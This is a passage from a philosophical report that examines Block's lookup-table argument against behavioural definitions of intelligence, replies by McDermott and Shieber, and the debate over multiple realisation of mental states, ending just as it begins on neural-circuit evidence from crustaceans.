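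A reply of this kind depends on finding a flaw in the machine's behaviour. One possible flaw is that a machine whose programmers finished last year cannot discuss this morning's news. Block answers that intelligence does not require knowledge of current events, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. Another possible flaw is that the tree version gives the same replies to any two judges who type the same remarks, which the judges could discover by comparing notes. But a series of interviews can count as one long conversation, which a larger table could cover.

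The machine also fails when the conversation outlasts the table. A critic might therefore leave the length of the test open, so that the programmers could not prepare for it. Block responds that people have limits too, since few could pass a ninety-year test and nobody could pass a five-hundred-year one. The critic may answer that a person could go on forever if we set aside death, boredom and the limits of memory. But this requires distinguishing a person's language mechanisms from their memory and motivation, and a behaviourist is not supposed to define intelligence by such internal components.

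A large enough table would have none of these faults. A defence of behaviourism like Ben-Yami's would have to identify a fault in behaviour that no larger table could correct and that intelligent people do not share.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Block claims that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. An obvious objection is that this could be said of any machine people design. Block answers with the example of a pun. If the table machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply in that same conversation. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could make puns that its designers never thought of. Its intelligence would be its own, just as children's intelligence is their own even though their parents worked hard to produce it.

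He also compares the machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because an intelligent person is at the other end. But the person on the radio has to hear each question, whereas the programmers finished their work before the conversation began. So the table machine itself has the capacity to reply, unlike the radio.

Critics might also accuse Block of changing the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about internal processes. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves into his game against the other. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, and anyone who learned this would stop treating the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence. The ordinary concept of intelligence therefore already allows that performance can mislead.

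These examples suggest that the machine is unintelligent because it borrows its replies. A behaviourist could then say that sensible conversation always indicates intelligence somewhere, and that the only mistake is to attribute it to the machine instead of its authors. Block answers this objection in a footnote by imagining that the same machine came into existence by cosmic accident. It would have no authors, but he thinks it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing is so elementary.

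This makes the nature of the processing crucial, but Block says little about it, and wishes he could say more. He thinks intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He points out that one can reject a definition of life that applies to paper clips without having a better definition. That is a fair reply if one already agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but it gives doubters little reason to agree.

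### McDermott's compiled table

Drew McDermott (2013) argues in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the lookup table could be an optimised version of an intelligent program, with the same intelligence but a shorter life.

McDermott begins by ruling out tables that people write. An actor who secretly typed Aunt Bertha's replies would not be a legitimate contestant in a Turing test. Now suppose a huge team of actors prepares a reply to every remark the judge might make next, and the system plays back the one that fits. The judge would still be communicating with the actors, with a short delay. The actors could stay two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually prepare the whole tree of possible conversations. McDermott sees no length of delay at which the judge would stop communicating with them, so he thinks a table written this way only transmits the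 actors' intelligence.

A table could come about in another way if a computer program could accurately model Aunt Bertha's mind. McDermott leaves open whether such a program would have conscious experience, but he thinks that anyone who takes cognitive science seriously must allow that it might capture the rest of her psychology. The program runs in a loop. It reads a remark, reacts to it using a store of beliefs, updates the beliefs and waits for the next remark. He then transforms it as follows:

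1. The conversation lasts an hour, so the loop can run only a limited number of times.
2. After the instruction to read a remark, insert a separate branch for each remark the judge could type.
3. Within a branch, the remark and the program's beliefs are both known, so compute the reply in advance and replace the reasoning with an instruction to print it.
4. Do the same for the next remark in each branch, and continue until the hour runs out.

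The remaining program is the lookup table, a list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed these remarks, print this reply". Compilers, which translate source code into a form a machine can run, make similar changes on a small scale to speed programs up. The program behaves the same after every change, and McDermott finds no plausible step at which it would lose its intelligence. He also warns against imagining the machine as a clerk who looks things up, then concluding that the whole system does not understand because the clerk does not. He finds the same mistake in the Chinese room argument.

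The two ends of the series can still differ without a sharp boundary between them. Removing enough grains of sand turns a heap into something else, even though removing one never obviously does. The original program and the table differ in a relevant way. In the program, a single stored belief that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb influences every answer about him. In the table, each answer is a separate entry, and changing one would leave the others as they were. McDermott himself notes that the store of beliefs disappears during the process, leaving only an enormous collection of dispositions to reply in place of each belief. Causal-role functionalists deny that such dispositions are enough. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, whom McDermott quotes, similarly object that the table's earlier states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones.

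The third step also has a problem. To compute a reply in advance, the compiler has to run the model's own code on the remark. If running that code amounts to thinking, the thinking happens while the compiler builds the table, and the finished machine plays back the results. By McDermott's own rule about actors, the machine would then seem to be a channel for somebody else's intelligence.

McDermott's official conclusion is only that we cannot dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent. He is right that the simplicity of the lookup step does not settle the question by itself, because the table as a whole is far from simple. But his argument is more help to a behaviourist than to a causal-role functionalist, who can object that the table lacks beliefs.

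### How big the table would be

If the judge types only 100 words, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings.

Nearly all of these are gibberish. Shannon found that English carries about one bit of information per character, a figure Shieber (2007) also relies on in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. At five characters per word, 100 words carry about 500 bits, so about 2⁵⁰⁰ of the strings, or roughly 10¹⁵⁰, read like ordinary English. The observable universe contains some 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom would need about 10⁷⁰ universes. Even this table would be too small to handle a judge who typed nonsense as a test, and it would cover only 100 words, which take half a minute to say at a normal speaking rate.

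Block quotes a rough estimate that a lookup table for an hour-long Turing test would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. McDermott allows the judge up to 500 characters per turn and counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each one, after excluding most gibberish. Over about fifty exchanges, his tree of possible conversations has more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ branching points.

Block suggests shrinking the table by limiting the test to Basic English, which has only 850 words, but that still allows about 10²⁹³ strings of 100 words. He also suggests combining a smaller table with tricks like those of ELIZA. An example from McDermott illustrates such tricks. The judge says that his name is Pradeep and asks the machine to remember it. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every name he might have given. A program that stores the name in a memory slot needs only one set, but it now retains a fact about the judge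 and uses it later. The more the programmers shrink the table this way, the less the program resembles a table, and the less obvious it is that the machine lacks intelligence.

### The argument from compactness

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, grants Block's point that an unintelligent machine that passes the Turing test is conceivable, but argues that no real machine could pass by using a table. He adds a condition about storage to the behavioural definition, so that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

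A table that sorted every list of thirty whole numbers from 0 to 999 would need 1,000³⁰ entries, or 10⁹⁰, while insertion sort needs only a few lines of code. If a laptop can sort any such list, it must be using some general procedure and not a complete table. Compactness therefore rules out the table, but it doesn't require any particular process, since the laptop could be using insertion sort or merge sort.

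The same reasoning limits the length of test that a memorising machine could pass. At one bit per character, the number of likely conversations doubles with every extra character, so doubling the machine's storage lets it cover only one more character. Shieber estimates very generously that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 664, so a memorising machine the size of the universe could cover conversations of only roughly 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would still be only about 800 words.

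The limit falls further because signals take time to cross a large machine. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates that no memorising machine could last more than about 27 seconds, even if it stored a bit in each of the smallest volumes recognised in physics. If storage capacity depends on surface area, as work on quantum gravity suggests, the limit is about 18 seconds. A machine with a one-mile radius that stored a terabit per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds. In a 2015 blog post about the paper, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, he puts the limit at "a few seconds", which is closest to the last of these figures.

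A judge hears only one conversation and has to infer that the machine could have handled others. Shieber compares this to estimating how much of a dartboard is red by throwing darts at random. Suppose a machine counts as having the general capacity if it can respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. If a judge tries *k* sequences at random, the probability that a machine below this standard will respond sensibly to at least three-quarters of them is less than e^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

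Real judges don't choose their remarks at random from everything a person could type. Shieber notes that a judge who adapts to earlier answers may catch a weak machine sooner. But a judge who sticks to familiar topics gives an advantage to a machine that has stored replies about them, so the inference is weaker when the questions are less varied. Shieber acknowledges that demonstrations can mislead observers in this way.

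In his 1981 paper, Block considered a condition like compactness, which Daniel Dennett had proposed at a conference in 1978 in response to an earlier version of the paper. Block replied that anyone who adds the condition has accepted psychologism, because it concerns how the machine works inside. He also argued that if the condition requires a system to avoid exponential growth altogether, people may fail it, since our minds may only postpone the growth long enough to get by. If postponing is enough, some improved version of his machine might qualify. Shieber's calculations largely rule out that possibility for a pure table, which cannot postpone the growth for even a minute. They don't answer the charge of psychologism, but Shieber doesn't need to deny that compactness is an internal property, because he claims that behaviour, together with a weak assumption about physics, can reveal it.

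Pruss (2024) proposes a simpler rule, which limits a contestant's memory to within a factor of ten or so of a human's. Turing guessed that about 10⁹ bits would be enough to play the imitation game well. A memory limit excludes the table directly, but examiners then have to look at something other than the machine's replies.

Even a compact machine might be unintelligent. Block imagines a computer that predicts your behaviour by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body, or by applying a complete psychological theory of you. It could continue indefinitely by reusing the same equations, so its storage need not grow exponentially. He suggested that such machines are "arguably" not intelligent, since they compute what you would think without thinking it themselves. But he gave only part of an argument for this, and according to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that his claim about the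 psychological simulator went too far. Causal-role functionalists have particular reason to resist that claim if the simulator's internal states affect one another as yours do. Shieber claims to have answered only the argument from memorisation, and leaves open whether another argument might defeat the Turing test.

### A table that is possible only in principle

A definition of intelligence has to hold in every possible case, including those that the laws of physics exclude, so the physical impossibility of the table does not save the behavioural view as a definition. Block suggested that the machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, because its tapes could then fit inside a head. Shieber replies that the limits from quantum gravity hold however finely matter divides. Either way, the main argument requires only that the table be logically possible.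 Anyone who agrees that the table would have the right outputs and no intelligence has to give up the behavioural definition.

The lookup table does not refute the narrower claim that, in the actual world, any machine that passes a demanding test is intelligent. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot read Turing in this way, and on their reading an impossible machine is no counterexample. The restriction to the actual world makes a difference, although McDermott cannot see one. A smoke alarm can be a reliable sign of fire even if we can imagine a world full of false alarms. To show that the Turing test is unreliable in practice, a critic would need an unintelligent process that could pass it and that somebody could build, and nobody could build a complete table of conversations.

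So one can accept psychologism and still treat a long, varied conversation as good evidence that a machine is not just looking up its replies. How strongly the conversation supports intelligence depends on what other compact processes could produce the same replies, and the thought experiment doesn't let us estimate that. Combinatorial explosion also makes a lookup table impractical only for open-ended conversation, not for a fixed list of known questions. A complete table of answers to 1,000 such questions has 1,000 entries and would fit easily on a phone. This difference matters when the lookup table comes up in the 2026 dispute over AGI.

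## Multiple realisation: the argument and its critics

The best-known argument that a mind need not consist of brain tissue appears in Putnam's *The nature of mental states* (1975), first published in 1967 as "Psychological Predicates". Putnam wrote about pain and hunger, but other philosophers soon extended the argument to mental states in general, and most came to regard it as decisive. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) note that fewer than six of the 79 essays in the 2021 edition of a large philosophy of mind anthology seriously consider the view that multiple realisation is false. They think the argument is much weaker than its reputation suggests.

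### From hunger to psychology as a whole

Putnam opposed the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O. To defend the theory for pain, he argued, someone would have to find a physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain. The state would have to be possible in the brains of mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that can feel pain, but impossible in the brain of any creature that cannot feel pain.

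Putnam admitted that pain might have the same physical basis in every species. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, but ended up with almost the same structure, and the physical basis of pain might have converged in the same way. But identity theorists claimed that every psychological state has a single physical basis, so one exception would refute them. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological term, such as "hungry", applies to both a mammal and an octopus although their physical states differ.

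The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument in a form close to this:

1. At least some mental kinds can have realisers of distinct physical kinds.
2. If a mental kind can have realisers of distinct physical kinds, it is not identical with any one of them.
3. At least some mental kinds are therefore not identical with any one physical kind.

Premise 2 depends on the logic of identity. If hunger were identical with the mammal's state and also with the octopus's state, those two states would be identical with each other, which contradicts the assumption that they are distinct.

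An identity theorist could respond by identifying hunger with a list of alternatives: the mammal's state, or the octopus's state, or some other. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, gave several reasons to reject it. Almost any physical state might realise almost any mental state in some system or other, so there is no guarantee that each mental state has its own list. Even if it does, the match might be accidental rather than lawlike.

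The lists could also lead to a contradiction. Suppose one kind of physical state realises hunger at one time and fear at another, so it must appear on both lists. Any state on the hunger list is enough to make a creature hungry, and any state on the fear list is enough to make it afraid. Every creature in that physical state would then have to be both hungry and afraid. Adding times and places to the lists would remove the contradiction, but the lists would no longer express general laws.

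Block and Fodor supported premise 1 with three kinds of evidence. After an early injury, some right-handed people develop language in the right hemisphere, so different brain structures can apparently serve the same function. Unrelated species under similar pressures can evolve similar behaviour with different anatomy, and the same may be true of their psychology. And for any physical state that accompanies a mental state in some organism, engineers could probably build a machine that has a similar psychology but lacks that physical state. Block and Fodor concluded that the identity theory does not describe mental states abstractly enough.

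Fodor (1974) extended the argument to all the special sciences, meaning those other than basic physics. Reductionists held that the laws of psychology or economics should follow from the laws of physics through "bridge laws" that match each psychological or economic kind with a physical one. If a psychological kind has many realisers, the physical side of its bridge law is a long list, and Fodor thought such a list very unlikely to appear in any real law of physics. He also pointed out that reductionism oddly implies that the more a special science succeeds, the more it ought to disappear.

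An example from Pylyshyn illustrates what psychology would lose. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. From what he has seen, what he knows and what he intends, we can predict that he will almost certainly dial 1 again. We could not find the same rule by studying nerves and muscles, because people can learn the emergency number, notice a crash and press the buttons in countless physically different ways.

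Fodor's argument does not require anything non-physical. The string "1 1 2" contains three numerals but only two types of numeral. Similarly, each episode of hunger can be a physical event even if the episodes do not all belong to one physical type. Fodor accepted that each mental episode is a physical event, a view called token physicalism, and rejected only the claim that each mental type is a physical type.

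In 1988 Putnam turned the argument against his own earlier functionalism. He argued that systems in different computational states can share the same mental state, so mental states are not computational kinds either. If he is right, the reasoning that shows minds do not depend on particular materials also shows they do not depend on particular programs. Multiple realisability would then be much closer to the claim that many processes can produce the same output profile.

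### Possible cases and actual cases

Premise 1 is only the claim that a mental kind *can* have different realisers. Many philosophers call this claim multiple realisability, and reserve "multiple realisation" for the claim that some mental kinds actually do. Martians in pain are hypothetical, so they can support only the claim about possibility. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, mentions that humans have memories because of the hippocampus and bees because of brain structures called mushroom bodies. This would be an actual case of multiple realisation if humans and bees share one kind of memory.

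Putnam could use merely possible creatures as counterexamples because identity theorists claimed that their identities held as laws of nature, which cover every physically possible creature. Later philosophers argued that identities hold necessarily, and on that view a single possible exception refutes an identity claim. But a psychologist cannot learn from a possible exception how many realisers a capacity has or how much they differ.

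Critics object that Polger and Shapiro discuss only actual cases. Polger and Shapiro reply that claims about possibility need evidence too, and that the best evidence would be widespread actual cases, which they think are lacking. They are right that imagining a silicon creature in pain doesn't establish that the laws of nature allow one. But the cases need not be widespread, because one such creature would establish the possibility.

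Polger and Shapiro suspect that most philosophers believe in multiple realisability because of computers. Software runs on many kinds of hardware, so if thinking is computing, it seems that thinking could too. This inference requires that thinking literally be computing, not merely resemble it. One can describe digestion as a function with undigested food as input and digested food as output, but nobody concludes that stomachs are computers. Neuroscientists also use "computation" loosely, sometimes for whatever internal processes explain cognition.

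This objection weakens a popular reason for premise 1, but it does not show that the premise is false. A functionalist could accept that brains are not computers and still hold that a computer could fill the roles that define intelligence, but would need another reason to think so.

### Local identities

David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 with a lottery example. The statements "there is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem inconsistent until someone adds that the numbers come from different weeks. In the same way, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs.

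Temperature is a scientific precedent for reducing a property that is realised in different ways. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. A solid needs a different account because its molecules can only vibrate within a lattice, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Philosophers of science still treat temperature as a textbook case of reduction, carried out separately for each kind of matter. Jaegwon Kim proposed similar "local reductions" of psychology, with separate bridge laws for each type of physical structure.

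Opponents answered that the types might have to be extremely narrow. Terence Horgan suggested that, for all anyone knows, one person's mental states could have radically different neural realisers even at a single moment. Local reductions would then cover so little that they would hardly count as science. John Bickle replied that temperature also has radically different realisers within a single gas, since its molecules can have the same average energy in indefinitely many arrangements.

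This exchange limits what the original argument can establish. Differences among realisers rule out a single identity for all creatures, but scientists can still explain each creature's psychology in terms of its own physical workings. An account of how human intelligence works in the brain could therefore be correct and complete without applying to any machine.

### Jade and the problem of carrying findings over

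Kim also argued that a property with very different realisers is a poor subject for science. His example was jade, which is either of two minerals with different compositions, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist tests many samples of jade, finds them all green, and then discovers that every sample was jadeite. The tests would give no reason to expect nephrite to be green, so they would not confirm a law that jade is green.

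If pain has one realiser in humans and a very different one in Martians, "pain" may be like "jade", a single name for two different minerals. Experiments on people would support laws about human pain but not about Martian pain. Kim's reasons were that scientific kinds group things by their causal powers, and that each instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of its realiser. If the realisers have different powers, human pain and Martian pain belong to different scientific kinds, and psychology divides into human psychology, Martian psychology and so on.

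Colin Klein makes a similar point about brittleness. Materials scientists have learnt a great deal about brittle steel, but little or none of it applies to brittle glass. He concludes that properties such as brittleness, which apply to very different materials, are seldom real scientific kinds, though he thinks they can still be useful in idealised models.

Fodor answered Kim in 1997 by denying that pain is like jade. Being jade is just being jadeite or nephrite, so nobody should expect laws about jade beyond those about the two minerals. A functional kind, by contrast, is defined without mentioning particular realisers, and scientists have to find out whether its laws hold across different realisers.

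The example of temperature supports Fodor on this point. The gas laws, which relate temperature to pressure and volume, do not hold for a block of iron. But heat flows from a hotter body to a colder one whatever they are made of. A property with very different realisers can therefore support some general laws but not others, and only research can establish which laws hold across realisers.

In 1997 Block gave a reason to expect at least some shared laws about minds. In Disney films teacups think and talk, but in the real world anything that does so needs more structure than a teacup. Block's Disney Principle is that the laws of nature limit the ways of building something that meets a given description. Things that meet the description may therefore be alike in other ways too. But this reply also creates a problem for functionalists, because tighter limits on how a mind can be built leave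 fewer possible kinds of realiser.

### Comparing minds coarsely and brains finely

In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale questioned whether the usual examples of multiple realisation involve different realisers. They noticed that philosophers tend to describe mental states coarsely, so that an octopus and a person both count as hungry if they behave in roughly similar ways. But they describe brains so finely that small differences put them in different kinds. Bechtel and Mundale argued that this mismatch creates the appearance of multiple realisation, and that mental kinds and brain kinds match up across species when both are described at the same level of detail.

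The two sorting programs from the start of this report illustrate the objection. Insertion sort and merge sort look like different realisers of one capacity if we define the capacity as returning the right list and the realiser as the exact sequence of comparisons. The apparent multiple realisation disappears if we describe the process more coarsely, as comparing pairs of numbers and rearranging them, because both programs then count as the same realiser. It also disappears if we describe the capacity finely enough to include how many comparisons a reversed list takes, because the programs then have different capacities.

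Putnam had partly anticipated this. He expected different species to have similar psychological states only "within wide and ill defined limits", and he attributed the similarity to how people identify those states. We would not call an animal thirsty unless it seemed to look for drink and to stop once it had drunk enough. Some of what thirsty animals have in common therefore comes from our criteria for calling them thirsty.

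Bechtel and Mundale also appealed to research practice. Neuroscientists have learnt about human vision by experimenting on monkeys, which would make little sense if the two species saw by unrelated mechanisms. Bechtel and McCauley (1999), in *Heuristic Identity Theory (or Back to the Future)*, add that identity claims are working hypotheses that guide research. The great majority of brain studies have used non-human brains, so researchers constantly assume that species share mechanisms.

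Ken Aizawa replied that scientists can compare the brains of different species even if some psychological properties have several realisers. Shapiro, himself a critic of multiple realisation, had a different objection to the argument from research practice. Bechtel and Mundale's examples compare brain structures that species inherited from a common ancestor, and such structures would be expected to be similar. A fair test would be to look for different brains that produce similar psychological abilities.

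The complaint about grain is harder to answer, but it depends on the assumption that functions and mechanisms can be compared on a single scale of detail. There is no obvious way to decide whether "returns the right list for every input" is as detailed a description as "inserts each number in turn". Programmers choose the level of detail that suits their purpose. If they need a sorted list and have plenty of time, they have good reason to group the two programs together by what they do, while still distinguishing them by how they do it.

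Aizawa also describes cases in which the shared property is exactly the same, however finely one measures it. He calls these compensatory differences, because a change in one feature of the realiser makes up for a change in another. For instance, a wire's resistance depends on its length divided by its cross-sectional area, so doubling both leaves the resistance unchanged. The two wires have the same resistance for different reasons, but they resist current by the same kind of process. Such cases therefore give less support to the claim that very different processes can produce the same result.

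### Shapiro's corkscrews

In 2000 Shapiro argued that many supposed cases of multiple realisation fail because the differences do not matter to the function. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realisations of a corkscrew, because colour makes no difference to pulling corks. He made the same point about a waiter's corkscrew in steel and one in aluminium, since both metals are rigid enough for the job.

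Shapiro turned this into a dilemma:

- If two realisers share the properties that enable them to perform the function, they are not really different realisers.
- If they share few or none of those properties, few or no interesting laws apply to both, so there is little reason to treat them as one scientific kind.

Mousetraps illustrate the second possibility. One might snap a metal bar shut and another might hold the mouse in glue. They have very little in common except that they catch mice, and Shapiro calls such generalisations "numbingly dull".

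Carl Gillett rejected the first half of the dilemma. He accused Shapiro of assuming a "flat" view of realisation, on which a property and its realiser belong to the same object. On the "dimensioned" view that Gillett attributes to Fodor, the properties of an object's parts realise the properties of the whole. Iron atoms and aluminium atoms form different bonds, yet both make a lever rigid. The steel and aluminium levers could therefore realise rigidity in different ways even if they do not pull a cork in different ways. Gillett's reply lets many differences in material count as multiple realisation, but it does not show that any of these cases involve different processes.

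The second half of the dilemma is too pessimistic about shared laws, as sorting again shows. Every method that sorts by comparison, including insertion sort, merge sort and any not yet invented, needs at least five comparisons to guarantee sorting four numbers. This limit is far from obvious, and it follows from the task rather than from any mechanism. If some tasks that require intelligence have similar limits, very different intelligent systems would share laws worth knowing.

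### A checklist for genuine cases

Polger and Shapiro developed the lesson of the corkscrews into explicit criteria, first in a 2012 paper and then in their 2016 book. They compare how two sciences classify the same pair of systems. One science, such as psychology, studies the function, and another, such as neuroscience, studies the realisers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them, the criteria amount to four questions:

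1. Does the science of the function put the two systems in the same kind?
2. Does the science of the realisers put them in different kinds?
3. Are the features that make them different realisers among the features that enable them to perform the shared function?
4. Does the difference between the realisers go beyond the individual differences that the science of the function already recognises between the two systems?

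All four answers must be yes. Polger and Shapiro summarise the third requirement as being "differently the same". A red laptop and a black one that both run merge sort fail this requirement, because the colour of the case plays no part in the sorting. The fourth question excludes cases in which the physical difference only explains why one system performs slightly differently from the other. Polger and Shapiro therefore reject a proposed example from colour vision. People with normal colour vision have slightly different light-sensitive pigments, but these differences correspond to ordinary individual differences in how people see colour.

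Insertion sort and merge sort pass the test if the function is to return the right answer for every list. They belong together by that standard, yet programmers classify them as different algorithms. The difference lies in inserting or merging, which is how each program puts the numbers in order. Since their answers never differ, the difference between the algorithms cannot merely reflect a difference in the answers. But if the function includes finishing a reversed list within a certain number of comparisons, the two programs can fail the first question, because one may meet that limit when the other does not.

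Philosophers have criticised the checklist on several grounds. Mark Couch asks who decides which differences are relevant. Polger and Shapiro sometimes leave this to the sciences concerned and sometimes make it depend on which properties actually explain the function, and these two standards could give conflicting answers. The result may also depend on how one describes the systems. In 2012 Polger and Shapiro denied that camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects were a genuine case of multiple realisation, but in 2016 they counted them as one.

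Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks Polger and Shapiro's criteria suit corkscrews better than living things. Organisms maintain their functions while their parts constantly change, which biologists call robustness. She suspects the fourth question would exclude many such cases, even though they seem to involve one function and several ways of maintaining it. Polger and Shapiro could reply that robustness is important but should not be called multiple realisation. But if their criteria exclude robustness, finding few cases that meet them would not show that biological functions depend on one fixed mechanism.

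Polger and Shapiro allow that multiple realisation may happen, but they claim that genuine cases are relatively rare, and too rare to justify preferring functionalism to a modest identity theory. On that theory, identities between mental and brain states play an important part in the best scientific models. Ronald Endicott objects that Polger and Shapiro give few, if any, examples of such identities.

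### Defences from scientific practice

Aizawa and Gillett argue that scientists find multiple realisation everywhere and are not troubled by it. Vision researchers, for example, find it at every level, from the proteins in a nerve cell to the abilities of a whole person. Aizawa and Gillett think philosophers resist this conclusion because they wrongly associate multiple realisation with the idea that psychologists can ignore the brain.

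When scientists discover different mechanisms behind one ability, they can either keep the ability as a single kind with several realisers or divide it into several kinds. Critics of multiple realisation tend to expect scientists to divide it, and the history of memory research seems to support these critics, since psychologists now distinguish several types of memory. Aizawa and Gillett argue that this history is more complicated, and that whether researchers divide a kind depends on what their psychological theories require.

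Carrie Figdor bases her defence on *degeneracy*, a term from biology for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. Neuroscientists have used degeneracy to explain why brain-imaging studies sometimes find activity in different areas when different people perform the same task, or when one person repeats it. Figdor separates cases of degeneracy that count as multiple realisation from those that do not. She concludes that multiple realisability is a viable empirical hypothesis, a more modest claim than Putnam's "overwhelmingly probable".

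In a 2011 paper, Daniel Weiskopf compared the early stages of vision in different species. He argued that different physical mechanisms converge on common functional properties at several levels, and that this convergence does not depend on describing minds in less detail than brains. He also held that convergence is compatible with general constraints on how cognitive systems evolve, so defenders of multiple realisation need not claim that anything at all could realise a mind.

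These defences give good reason to reject the idea that neuroscientists must assume one mechanism for each function, but they don't show how often the mechanisms differ as processes. Bickle, for instance, argues that very different animals share the molecular machinery that makes memories last, while Aizawa replies that the proteins in this machinery vary between species. Both could be right about the facts and still disagree about whether the variation amounts to a different way of remembering.

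### Cao on finely specified functions

Rosa Cao accepts functionalism but doubts that it makes minds multiply realisable. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022), she argues that a function limits what can perform it, and that the brain's functions are so intricate that few materials other than living tissue may be able to perform them.

Philosophers often support multiple realisability by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person would presumably carry on talking as before. This is easy to imagine if a neuron only receives electrical signals and either fires or does not. But neurons also respond to chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, including the gas nitric oxide, and they interact with neighbouring cells called astrocytes. They also change as they work,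 which alters how they respond to later signals. Many of these activities also help keep the cell alive. A replacement chip would have to reproduce every activity that matters to the brain's function.

A computer might simulate these activities, but Cao points out that speed is part of many functions. A creature that takes an hour to notice a predator has not performed that function. Simulating less than a millisecond of interaction between just two proteins takes enormous computing power, so a simulation that is possible in principle may be too slow to perform the function.

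Cao thinks biology matters only because of what it does, so anything else that did the same things would be just as good, though she doubts that much else could. Pelczar contrasts her view with Block's more recent position that biology contributes something non-functional to the mind.

Her argument also gives functionalists a new answer to the lookup table. She says that people misdescribe the example when they credit the table with the functional organisation of a mind, since no physically possible table could have it. A causal-role functionalist can accept this answer, but it doesn't save the behavioural view as a definition, for the reasons given in the previous section.

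The scope of Cao's conclusion depends on which of a brain's activities belong to its mental functions. A liver cell and a neuron both use energy, but nobody includes energy use in the definition of a belief. Chirimuuta suggests that the important patterns may lie at a middle level of description, much as a tornado's spiral persists while the air that forms it keeps changing. If so, a machine might reproduce the patterns without the chemistry. Cao agrees that such descriptions would be useful but doubts that they are likely to exist.

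### When the property is general intelligence

Unlike pain or hunger, general intelligence is made up of many abilities, and systems can achieve the necessary breadth and depth with different strengths. A machine could be much better than people at algebra and somewhat worse at judging distances, and still count as generally intelligent. Its abilities don't have to match a human's exactly, although Couch and Shapiro demand proof of an exact match in other supposed cases of multiple realisation.

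This tolerance makes multiple realisability easier to defend but less informative. Bechtel and Mundale would say that a person and a machine belong to the same kind only because the description is so loose. Kim's jade example would then apply especially well, since much of what psychologists have learnt about intelligent people might not be true of intelligent machines. For example, even if people who are good at one sort of problem tend to be good at another, machines might not be.

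The breadth of general intelligence narrows the range of processes that could realise it, because every additional task rules some out. Open-ended conversation already excludes a pure lookup table. A system that also has to learn, plan and cope with new situations must meet all these demands at once, within limits of time and memory. Block's Disney Principle suggests that systems able to do this will share a good deal of structure, but it gives no estimate of how much.

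So the number of possible realisers depends on how many abilities the property includes and how finely one specifies each. Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about multiple realisation for very specific capacities under restricted conditions, where fewer of the brain's functional properties matter. Her doubts concern the whole range of mental states in a living organism. General intelligence is broad, but one can specify it solely by the answers a system gives. Then nitric oxide and astrocytes matter only if a system cannot produce those answers without something that performs their functions. If the specification also requires human reaction times, errors and ways of learning, many more of these details could become essential.

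Cao also warns against inferring that problem solving must be multiply realisable from the fact that its output can take many forms. A chess move can be a pattern of pixels, a spoken phrase or the movement of a wooden piece because people know how to translate between them. The process that chose the move might still have very few realisers.

Polger and Shapiro similarly deny that two systems share a psychological function just because they behave alike in the same circumstances. Danny Booth objects that scientists sometimes classify mental kinds by behaviour alone, at least for experimental purposes. For intelligence, this disagreement affects the first question on the checklist. On the behavioural view, a person and a machine with the right outputs already share the property, and the only remaining question is whether they produce those outputs differently. A causal-role functionalist has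 to examine their internal states before deciding whether they share it.

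## Evidence from brains and from intelligence test scores

Sorting programs and imagined Martians illustrate the idea of multiple realisation but do not show how often it happens. That evidence has to come from nature, where creatures with different nervous systems often have similar abilities. Under Polger and Shapiro's checklist, such a case is genuine multiple realisation only if relevantly different kinds of mechanism perform the same function.

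### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Lobsters and crabs have a small cluster of nerve cells that drives muscles in the gut. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set the properties of this circuit. They reduced it to three model cells, a pacemaker that bursts by itself and two followers, LP and PY, that fire when the pacemaker stops inhibiting them. Seven inhibitory connections link the cells.

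The researchers then tried every combination of settings. Five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY give 150 combinations of cells. Four of the connections could each take five strengths, and the three leading to PY could each take six, which gives 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of connections. Together these give 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits, which took a computer cluster several months to simulate.

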